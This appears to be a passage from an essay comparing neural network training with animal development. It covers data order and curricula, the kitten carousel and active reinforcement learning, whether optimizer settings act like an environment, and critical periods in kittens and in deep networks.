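Often nobody deliberately picks the order. A program shuffles the data using a random seed, which determines the order. For the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, the software shuffled the documents of the Pile and then packed them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore changed both which documents shared a sequence and when the model was trained on them. Each run had 143,000 updates of 1,024 sequences each. After a good shuffle, any long stretch of training contains roughly the same kinds of text as any other.

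Engineers can also set a mixture, which determines how often the program draws from each source. They trained the language models GPT-3 and T5 on uneven mixtures, as Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) note in *When Do Curricula Work?* A curriculum orders examples by difficulty. In the version that Wu and colleagues studied, each example gets a difficulty score, and a pacing function determines how much of the sorted data is available at each point in training. A network might train on the easiest fifth of the images for 80% of the run and on all of them after that.

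Developers of large language models often divide pretraining into stages. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) describes a common pattern that starts with broad natural language and later adds more code, mathematics and tool use. If developers save valuable data for the end, fewer later updates can overwrite what the model learns from it. The drawback is that the model trains on this data only after its weights have adapted to other data.

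### Experience that an animal produces or selects

Before a mouse can see, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these waves, which begin before birth. Each stage depends on different cells and chemical signals. Shortly before the eyes open, the waves resemble the flow of images an animal sees as it moves forward, according to AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see*.

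*The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that in mice that lacked the normal waves of the first week after birth, the retina almost completely lost its selectivity for horizontal motion. The cells that normally detect this motion were present and responded to light, but they were much less sensitive to the direction of motion. Visual experience played a minimal role. How the waves produce this selectivity is still unknown.

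Networks can receive similar input, but an experimenter has to supply it. *ReWaRD* pretrained image networks on simulated retinal waves. The networks developed features much like those in the first visual area of the human brain, and their performance improved about as much as with a state-of-the-art pretraining method.

After birth, an animal's movements affect what it sees. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism carried the other along so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the drop from the shallow side.

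Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visually guided behavior. In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues gave each kitten both kinds of experience, which ruled out some differences between animals as an explanation. One eye was open while the kitten walked, and the other while a machine carried it. The kittens passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second.

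Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave kittens that could not walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing around a track, and these kittens learned to distinguish the drop. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less reason to pay attention did not. Kittens may therefore not need to walk to learn this, but seeing the right images wasn't enough. Attention is another way an animal influences its own input.

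Human infants show how this influence changes with age. *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) reviews recordings from head cameras that infants wore at home. Infants under three months saw faces for an average of 15 minutes per hour of recording, but one-year-olds saw them for only 6. A crawling infant sees mostly floor and has to sit up to see a person. Toddlers hold objects close, so a single object fills their view and hides the clutter behind it, and adults often name the object at that moment.

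Smith and colleagues call the order in which these views arrive a curriculum, though nobody planned it, and they leave open whether the order matters for later development. Other people also determine much of what an infant sees. Newborns can do little with their bodies, so they mostly see what caregivers put in front of them, often the caregivers' own faces. Two or three people accounted for over 80% of the images that contained a face.

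In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) divided head-camera recordings by the infants' age and trained networks on the groups in different orders. The networks learned best when they started with the youngest infants' recordings, so they benefited from an order that the infants' bodies had produced. The benefit came from the slowness and simplicity of those early views. This is indirect support for the idea that the order is useful to infants themselves.

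### What the order does to a network

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) observes that curricula seem fundamental to biological learning but largely irrelevant in many machine learning settings.

The main evidence for the second half of that statement comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained over 25,000 image classifiers. In the central experiment, they combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) and ran each of the 540 resulting strategies three times. The best of 540 strategies will look good partly by luck, so they also compared it with the best of 180 averages from ordinary shuffled runs. No order gave a statistically significant improvement.

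Easy-first training did help when some labels were wrong or when training was cut from 35,200 updates to 1,760 or 352. The short runs were meant to imitate training on datasets too large to repeat many times. A full-length run went through its images 100 times, so the negative result may not apply to language models that see most of their text only once or a few times.

Wu and colleagues also found that networks with similar architectures learned images in much the same order even when the data was shuffled. Showing easy images first hardly changed this order, but showing hard images first made the networks learn them sooner. So engineers only partly control the order in which a network learns examples by choosing the order in which to present them. One reason is that an example the network already predicts well barely changes the weights, whenever it appears.

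For language models, *PolyPythias* measured how much changing the seed matters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model, in which the loss spiked and performance dropped. The models agreed less on individual questions. The study measured agreement with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. From about update 10,000 onward, κ was around 0.5. If two models would match on a quarter of their answers by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they match on 62.5%. Models from different seeds thus reached similar scores while often giving different answers.

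These runs are weak evidence about the effect of data order, because each seed changed both the starting weights and the order. All the orders were also shuffles of the same text. Similar results from many shuffles do not imply that a deliberately different order would have little effect.

Harwani and Zheng studied deliberately different orders. They define "primacy bias" as the extent to which early data impairs a model's ability to fit later data, and measure it as

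Δ = (final loss after other data first) − (final loss after target data first),

where both models follow the same schedule in the second phase and loss means the error on target data. A positive Δ means that the early data got in the way.

In Harwani and Zheng's first experiment, small image networks trained for 30,000 updates on images with either correct or random labels. Both groups then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of them with correct labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended up clearly less accurate than those that had started with correct ones, even though they had mostly forgotten the random labels. Wide networks showed almost no difference. The narrow networks also used more of the same units for the early and late data. This fits Harwani and Zheng's explanation that small networks have to repurpose units while large ones can use others,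 but the evidence is only correlational.

The second experiment used language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, each model was trained on either English or one of four other kinds of text: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three of every four updates used English and the fourth used the other text. At all three sizes, models that started with the other text had a higher final loss on English. The effect persisted in the larger models because Harwani and Zheng also increased the amount of data and training with model size. The evidence that larger networks are less affected comes mainly from the image experiment.

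Their proposed remedy, "Exposure Therapy", gives each ordinary update a 30% chance of being replaced by one on English text from the later phase. This lowered the loss on English, and also the loss on both kinds of text combined. But both comparisons change the amount of English as well as its position:

| Training | English updates in first half | English updates in second half | Share of all updates |
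|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | about 30% | about 82.5% | about 56% |

The language-model results do not separate the effect of order from that of quantity. The largest model received 75,250 English updates when it started with English and 32,250 when it did not, and the extra English could well have helped. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, which would mean that extra English added little. But the largest model processed only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight in total, whereas Llama 3 trained on over 200 tokens per weight. The image experiment is more convincing because its second phase was much longer and the same imbalance hardly affected wide networks.

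Developers usually put English first and specialized text later. In further runs with this order, Exposure Therapy to the later text still generally helped. When the second phase contained no English, the models with 100 million weights gained little on code or mathematics but improved on German and Finnish, which share less with English than code and mathematics do.

### When the learner's behavior determines its data

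In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Each action affects what the agent observes next, so training also changes the data the agent learns from, much as learning to walk changes what a toddler sees.

Stages can appear in this setting too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, performance improved sharply and the local learning coefficient, a measure of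 the solution's complexity, rose.

Stages therefore don't require someone else to set the order of the data. But the experimenters still influenced these stages, since moving up and left is a sensible first strategy only because they put the cheese there so often.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based an experiment on the kitten carousel to test whether it matters that an agent generates its own data. An active agent played Atari video games and learned from its own play. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one.

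The agents estimate how much reward each action will bring. Suppose in some situation action A is worth 10 points and action B is worth 2, but the passive agent estimates B at 12. The active agent rarely chooses B, so the shared data contains little to correct the error. When the passive agent plays, it chooses B and does badly. An agent that learned from its own play would choose B, get the poor result and lower its estimate.

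The gap shrank substantially when only 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. These results are more robust than those from the kittens, but they come from game-playing agents, and the gap had a specific cause, the uncorrected estimates. They don't show that passive kittens failed for the same reason.

Passive learning can work well when the task is to recognize things rather than to act. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an earlier model that trained on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child and learned to associate some words with objects. Like the passive kitten, the model received views produced by another learner's movements. It remains uncertain how robust and general this kind of learning is.

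Many language models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes answers, people or programs score them, and the scored answers become training data. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, this process cannot reinforce it. People still choose the questions and how answers are scored, just as caregivers arrange much of an infant's surroundings.

The contrast with animals is therefore sharpest when a network trains on a fixed dataset, as in pretraining and later training on recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, the difference is one of degree.

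### Replaying a history with one change

A researcher who controls the data can not only fork a training run but also repeat the whole run from the first update with one change. The *PolyPythias* team released its shuffled datasets, so other researchers can train a modified model on the same text in the same order. Held and Hein, by contrast, had to compare two kittens that already differed in many ways.

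This control could settle the question that Harwani and Zheng's language models leave open. A researcher could train three copies of a network on one fixed list of batches, one in the original order, one in reverse and one in shuffled order. All three would train on the same text, so differences beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the order.

A similar experiment could show whether an apparent stage comes from the data schedule. Suppose a model's behavior changes abruptly at update 43,000, just when its training data switches from code to English. A researcher could repeat the run with the switch at update 30,000. If the behavior now changes near update 30,000, the schedule probably caused the change. If it still changes near update 43,000, the switch is a poor explanation.

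Reinforcement learning makes such comparisons harder, because changing an agent also changes all the data it collects afterward. Ostrovski and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the source of the data fixed. In one version of their experiment, they made two copies of a trained agent, stopped training one, and continued training the other on games that the first one played. The copies started with identical weights, so differences in starting weights could not explain the result. In all but the easiest games, the copy that kept training soon played much worse.

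## Whether optimizer settings are an environment

Two networks can start from the same weights, train on the same batches in the same order, and still end up different because their optimizer settings differ. Genetically identical animals also end up different if they grow up in different conditions. Optimizer settings resemble an environment in this respect, but whether they are one depends on how a setting produces its effect.

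### One genotype, several forms

To a developmental biologist, an organism's environment is everything outside it that affects how it develops, such as temperature, food, light and other animals. A reaction norm is the range of forms that one genotype produces across a set of environments. Biologists usually draw it as a line, with the environment on one axis and a trait on the other. The slope generally differs between genotypes, according to *Sources of epigenetic variation and their applications in natural populations*. Suppose plant A is 10 cm tall at 15 °C and gains 2 cm for each extra degree, while plant B is 16 cm tall at 15 °C and gains 0.5 cm. Plant B is taller below 19 °C and plant A is taller above it, so which genotype is taller depends on the temperature.

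In some reptiles, including the red-eared slider turtle, sex depends on incubation temperature. *Cloning and expression of R-Spondin1 in different vertebrates suggests a conserved role* reports that eggs kept at 26 °C all become males and eggs kept at 31 °C all become females. Temperature has this effect only during the middle third of incubation, but a short exposure can be enough. In *Responsiveness to cold snaps by turtle embryos depends on exposure timing*, eggs kept at around 27 °C all became males and hatched after 66 days. Eggs that spent just nine days at around 29.5 °C hatched after 64 days, only 3% sooner, but just 33% of them were male.

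Any fertilized honeybee egg can become a queen or a worker. *A genetic switch for worker nutrition-mediated traits in honeybees* describes how future queens receive large amounts of sugar-rich royal jelly, while future workers receive restricted amounts of a food with less sugar. Queens develop five days faster, yet they are heavier and have much larger ovaries. Biologists still disagree about whether the food's quality or quantity matters more. *Diet and Cell Size Both Affect Queen-Worker Differentiation through DNA Methylation* reports that larvae up to three days old can switch from the worker's path to the queen's, but that a switch after 3.5 days produces only intermediate forms.

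A bee larva's diet is part of its environment even though adult bees choose it. A network's settings could therefore also count as part of its environment, even though engineers choose them.

### Three ways to classify a setting

Optimizer settings arguably count as an environment because they can fill the environment's role in a reaction norm. An engineer can fix the architecture, seed and data, train copies at ten learning rates, and plot some feature of the trained networks against the learning rate.

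Settings also resemble the physics and chemistry of growth. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare them to the constants that govern a physical system. Their example is the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. In an embryo, the counterparts would be the rate at which a morphogen diffuses or the speed of a chemical reaction.

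A third option is to count settings as inherited machinery. Kaznatcheev and Kording write that settings were at first under "genetic" control, because researchers fixed them by hand and passed them on in published models. Settings then moved into development when programs began to search for good ones automatically.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that engineers can sometimes get the same result by changing either the optimizer settings or the architecture, which is another reason to group the two together. For example, a network can raise each weight to a power before using it. Small weights then change slowly, so training tends to leave many of them near zero. An optimizer that multiplies each update by a power of the weight's size has the same effect without any change to the network.

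This does not settle the question, because genes and surroundings can also substitute for each other. Kaznatcheev and Kording describe developmental processes that respond to a signal whether it comes from the embryo's own genes or from outside.

### How a learning rate rules out solutions

The learning rate might seem to affect only how fast a network reaches its solution. A simple case shows why it can also affect which solution the network reaches. Take a single weight w with the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward around its minimum at w = 0. The gradient is hw, so each update gives

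w(t+1) = w(t) − ηhw(t) = (1 − ηh) · w(t).

Every update multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The weight approaches the minimum only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/h. The table shows what happens at η = 0.1 when w starts at 1.

| Curvature h | Multiplier | w after one, two and three updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
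| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

A learning rate of 0.1 therefore excludes minima with a curvature above 20. If a loss has two equally low minima, with curvatures of 5 and 25, the weight can settle only in the flatter one at η = 0.1. At η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so it can settle in either.

Other settings also change the limit. Momentum adds a fraction β of each update to the next, and in its standard form it raises the limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the limit is 38 instead of 20.

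Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether this limit matters in real networks. They used the whole training set for every update and tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. By the calculation above, the weights should have diverged once the sharpness passed the limit, but the loss kept falling over long stretches, even though it went up and down over short ones. When the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began rising toward the new limit. Lowering the learning rate, as engineers commonly do at the end of a run, therefore also allows sharper solutions.

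The learning rate can even affect the sharpness of the finished network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the final sharpness is often just below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. But Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness typically drops late in training with the kind of loss that language models use. It also does not settle at a fixed value when each update uses a small batch, as in most training, although higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower.

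These results show that the learning rate affects the shape of the loss around a solution, but not that it affects what the network has learned. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

### Whether different optimizers learn different things

Better evidence comes from replacing the whole optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The basic optimizer for training on batches is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam adjusts the step for each weight based on the recent size of its gradients. Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update equally strong in every direction in which the gradient acts.

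Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the same handwritten digits in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam. The Shampoo networks' internal activity also occupied fewer dimensions, even though all the networks started from the same weights. The team tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training on each version according to test error, so a difference in speed is unlikely to explain the result.

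In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that the choice of optimizer affected how well networks handled new cases. They trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. With steps of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

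In simplified networks, gradient descent from small starting weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, with a plateau before each. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once, at the same rate. If this holds for larger networks, the stages that make training look like embryonic development result partly from the optimizer.

Neither optimizer is better in general. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits, each with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit, and then tested them on images without the pixel. SGD did better when the added pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright, so their lines cross, like those of the two plants.

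Other comparisons from 2026 are also mixed. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* reports that switching from Adam to Muon improved the recognition of three-dimensional shapes in all three architectures tested. But on two sets of molecular data, Muon's average results were about the same as Adam's or worse. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compares the two mathematically at equal loss, which removes the effect of training speed. In its simplified model, Muon separates the classes by a wider margin.

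The strongest evidence on the other side is *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used language models with up to 4.5 billion weights. To test whether changing the optimizer makes a model better at some text and worse at other text, or shifts its loss by the same amount everywhere, Zhang and colleagues trained models with six optimizers and compared their losses on many batches of unseen web text. After 10,000 updates, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by a nearly constant 0.07. From about update 2,000 onward, the agreement between Adam and each of the other five optimizers was above 0.95 after removing the constant shift, where 1 is perfect agreement.

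Changing the learning rate, momentum, schedule or weight decay affected how soon this agreement appeared, but not whether it appeared. Training one of the models on scientific papers or computer code instead of web text prevented the agreement. For this measure of behavior, the training data mattered much more than the optimizer settings.

However, the models' weights and internal activity grew less similar as training went on. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the loss over batches, which can hide differences on rare tokens, and the agreement did not appear on strings of random tokens. Their findings are therefore compatible with the result of Dragutinović and colleagues, who tested a case they had deliberately left out of training. Optimizer settings may have little effect on which familiar text a model predicts well but a large effect on its internal structure, which is what the developmental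 vocabulary mostly describes.

### Cues and physical disturbances

Optimizer settings change the outcome, but that alone does not make them an environment in the turtle's sense. *Does phenotypic plasticity initiate developmental bias?* (Parsons, McWhinnie and colleagues, 2019) describes the biologist Smith-Gill's distinction between active and passive responses. An active response is anticipatory and probably reflects the history of the lineage. For example, leaves reflect far-red light more than red light, so a plant with close neighbors receives relatively less red. Light-sensitive proteins detect the change, and the plant grows a longer stem, which helps it when crowded. A passive response is only a consequence of the conditions. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* (Schneider, 2022) gives the example of a plant that stays small because its soil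 lacks nitrogen.

The turtle's response to temperature looks active. Warm eggs produce female turtles, but in the tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, they produce males, according to *Screening of temperature-responsive signalling molecules during sex differentiation*. This suggests that warmth does not produce females simply by speeding up chemical reactions. Estrogen can also substitute for warmth. In *Estrogen receptor and temperature independently influence sex determination in the red-eared slider*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave estrogen to embryos at a temperature that normally produces males, and their sex organs developed typical female features. These findings are good evidence of a mechanism that links temperature to sex, though they do not show what advantage the link gives the turtle.

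A network has no such mechanism. The learning rate is not among its inputs, and no part of the network detects it. The learning rate acts through the multiplier 1 − ηh, and in plain gradient descent a higher rate always lowers the limit on curvature. No architecture can reverse this effect, whereas the tuatara's response to temperature is the reverse of the turtle's. Natural selection also favors responses to a cue when conditions during development predict later ones, but the learning rate does not predict what text a finished model will process. Engineers could supply the learning rate as an input and select, over many runs, networks that use it well, but ordinary training does neither.

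An environment need not act through cues, so their absence does not disqualify optimizer settings. Biologists count poor soil as part of a plant's environment even though the plant's small size is not an evolved response to a cue. Parsons and colleagues think any real response probably mixes active and passive elements.

The reply is sound, but it supports only a weak version of the view that optimizer settings are an environment. Nitrogen is a material that the plant uses up, so a shortage of it is more like a shortage of training data. A learning rate is part of the update rule. Its closest biological match is the general effect of temperature on the speed of chemical reactions, which is part of the physics and chemistry of growth.

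Settings also combine as physical constants do. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for SGD that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of updates, leaves the path of training nearly the same. The path depends on the ratio of the two settings, just as a wide pipe and a narrow one can have the same Reynolds number. A smaller batch can offset a lower learning rate because both enter the same equation. This differs from a turtle egg, where estrogen can replace warmth because both act on the same pathway.

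The physical reading therefore best explains what a setting does during a run. The analogy is imperfect because switching from SGD to Muon changes the update equation itself, not just a constant in it, while no embryo grows under different physics. The inherited-machinery reading still helps explain why a setting has the value it does, because engineers usually start from values that worked in earlier projects.

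Whether optimizer settings are treated as an environment affects where a researcher looks for an explanation. When temperature changes an animal's form, it makes sense to search for a sensor and the pathway it controls. If a structure forms only at high learning rates, it makes sense to examine the curvature of the loss and the noise in the updates. An abrupt change is not evidence of an evolved switch, because the simple calculation already gives an abrupt change at η = 2/h.

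The reaction norm is still worth borrowing as a method, because it does not depend on how a condition acts. A sequence of stages observed with one optimizer at one learning rate is a single point on the reaction norm. Researchers should train the same network on the same data across a range of settings before calling the sequence typical of an architecture.

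## Critical periods in brains and networks

A critical period is a window in which experience has lasting effects that the same experience does not have later. An animal's visual cortex becomes harder to change as the animal grows up, and a network's learning rate usually falls during training. Either change could make early experience matter more than late experience. Researchers have tested critical periods in networks more directly than any other concept from biological development. They give a network poor data early in training, switch to good data, and check whether it recovers.

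### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for at least a month. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that afterward, over 98% of the cells they recorded in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, did not respond to that eye. *Against cortical reorganisation* adds that the kittens saw very poorly with the reopened eye, and that the same procedure had far less effect on an adult cat.

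When both eyes stayed closed, more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel therefore proposed that the eyes compete for cells, and that an open eye gains connections as a closed one loses them.

*Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* puts the start of the critical period in kittens near the beginning of the fourth week of life. Kittens remain highly vulnerable between the sixth and eighth weeks, and the vulnerability disappears after the third month. In mice, the critical period peaks around day 28 and ends by day 35 to 40, according to *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*.

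### Opening, closing and reopening the window

In the standard account, the critical period opens when parvalbumin cells, which inhibit the cells around them, mature. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes two kinds of evidence for this. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen inhibition, can open the critical period early. Deleting an enzyme that cells need to make GABA, an inhibitory signal, can delay it indefinitely.

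A mesh of molecules, the perineuronal net, later forms around the parvalbumin cells and limits further change. The nets grow at about the time the critical period ends, and removing them from the visual cortex of adult animals restores plasticity, the capacity to change with new experience (*CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets* reviews the evidence). *Differential impacts of germline and adult aggrecan knockout in PV+ neurons* reports that after the gene for one component of the nets was deleted in the parvalbumin cells of adult mice, closing one eye shifted the cortex's responses toward the open eye, as it does in young mice. These experiments are good evidence that plasticity stays limited after the critical period because of a restraint that can be removed.

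Darkness can also undo the damage. *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods to Let Me See* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a kitten that had one eye closed from day 7 to day 37 and then spent ten days in total darkness. At first it could not see well enough to tell an open trapdoor from a closed one, but about two months later both eyes had normal acuity. The kitten was still in its critical period, so this case does not show that darkness can reopen a critical period that has closed.

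Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute that the window opens at all. Activity from the retina already shapes the cortex before the eyes open, so they find it implausible that vision would have no influence just afterward. They also cite recordings in which excitation and inhibition are as well balanced at eye opening as during the classic window. In their view, maturing inhibition consolidates changes that experience has already made, and a critical period is defined only by its closing. This dispute matters little for neural networks, because experiments on them mostly concern closure.

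### Blurred images early in training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) reported the founding experiment on networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a set number of blurred epochs (passes through the data), they switched to clear images for 160 epochs. The comparison network trained only on clear images, also for 160 epochs.

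If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the error. The team also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. The blur did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was improving quickly, and little or none later.

Networks recovered fully from two other early disturbances, upside-down images and scrambled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur falsely teaches a network that images have no fine structure. They compare the noise result with animals raised in the dark, which have a longer critical period and milder deficits.

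To look inside the networks, they measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights would affect the network's predictions. For a single weight w it is

F = E[(∂ log p / ∂w)²],

where p is the probability that the network gives to a label, and E is an average over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Adding this up over all the weights gives a total for the network. In training without blur, the total rose steeply and then fell once accuracy began to level off. The harm from a period of blur followed a similar curve. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as the network forming strong connections and the fall as a loss of its ability to reorganize them. They point out that the density of synapses in the visual cortex of macaques also rises and then falls.

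Fisher information can fall without any loss of connections, simply because a network becomes more certain. Suppose a classifier has one weight, w, and gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at w = 0 to about 0.018 at w = 4, because the classifier is then almost certain and a small change in w hardly affects its output. The evidence from individual layers is more convincing. A network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied heavily on its upper layers, and its middle layers remained underused long after the images became clear.

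The networks also resemble kittens less closely than one would think from the matching curves. Achille and colleagues compared their networks with kittens that had one eye closed, because there was too little data on animals with cataracts. But the networks had a single input, so there was no second eye to take over. One of the kitten curves shows how many cells lost their connection to the closed eye. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that such measures of ocular dominance (how strongly each eye drives a cell) have no clear relation to what an animal can see.

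### Competition between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, built a closer counterpart to two eyes, a network with two separate pathways whose outputs were added together. The network was linear, meaning each layer only multiplied its input by weights, which makes training mathematically tractable. The learning rate was constant.

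The team stopped updating the weights of pathway B for 150 epochs. When they did this at the start of training, pathway A learned every feature of the task. When they did it from epoch 750 onward, the two pathways had already learned each feature equally and stayed that way. A pause between those two points affected only the features that neither pathway had learned yet.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each pathway has two layers with equal starting weights, and let a and b be how much each pathway contributes to a feature of strength S. With time in suitable units, their equations reduce to

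da/dt = 2a(S − a − b) and db/dt = 2b(S − a − b).

Both contributions grow in proportion to their current size, so the ratio of a to b stays constant while both pathways are learning. Both stop growing when a + b = S. If S is 10 and both start at 0.01, each ends at 5 without interference. If B cannot learn until a has reached 1, the ratio is 100 to 1 when B starts learning, and a and b end at about 9.9 and 0.1. With more layers, the larger contribution also grows faster in proportion to its size, so the gap widens further.

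Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a more specific finding. In 1972, R. W. Guillery damaged part of the retina in a kitten's open eye while the other eye was closed. The closed eye later gained connections only for the damaged region. In their network, Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from pathway A and blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs. Pathway B then learned only the missing feature. It could therefore still learn, but pathway A had left no other error for it to correct.

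The lack of a late effect depends partly on how the team blocked the pathway. They froze its weights but still added its output to the total, whereas a closed eye sends no images. In the simple case, suppose both pathways contribute 5 and B's output then disappears. A's contribution grows to 10 to compensate. When B returns, the total is too large, and both contributions shrink in proportion, to about 6.7 for A and 3.3 for B. A late closure would therefore have a lasting effect, though a much smaller one than an early closure.

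In these experiments the network as a whole still learned the correct outputs, whichever pathway produced them. Kleinman and colleagues found that performance did fall in a different task, filling in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 grid of numbers. They trained networks first on a grid built from ten independent patterns and then on one built from five. After long training on the first grid, networks with two or three layers filled in the second less accurately than networks trained only on the second. Training on the first grid made no difference to a one-layer network, which did poorly either way.

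The loss disappeared when the networks were given 3,000 or more of the 10,000 entries instead of 2,000. With enough data, the early training did no permanent harm, so the effect was not a critical period in the strict sense. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes the competition between pathways from the loss of trainability that can affect a whole network over long training.

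### Warm starts and the learning rate

Training on early data can reduce a network's later accuracy even when that data is not corrupted. Companies often receive new data over time, and continuing from a network's previous weights, called a warm start, seems less wasteful than training a new network from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. With stochastic gradient descent, a ResNet-18 network classified 51.7% of new images correctly after a warm start and 56.2% after a fresh start from random weights. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The learning rate was a constant 0.001.

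Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, treats the warm start as one more kind of early deficit. Pawlak trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a schedule like that of Achille and colleagues. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 0.97 per epoch, so after t epochs it was 0.1 × 0.97^t. Every network received 160 epochs of clean data after its deficit, but the rate kept falling during the deficit:

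| Deficit epochs | Learning rate when clean data begins | Sum of the rates over 160 clean epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 0.047 |

A network with 140 deficit epochs therefore got as many clean epochs as the comparison network, but at a learning rate about 70 times lower. The smaller weight updates could be why it failed to recover.

Pawlak tested this by resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when the clean data began. After early training on only 1,000 images, the reset closed the gap. After early training on corrupted images, it greatly reduced the gap but did not quite close it. Higher new rates generally gave higher accuracy. The study covers only one architecture and one dataset, but Pawlak changed the suspected cause directly, so the result is strong evidence that the schedule produced much of the original effect.

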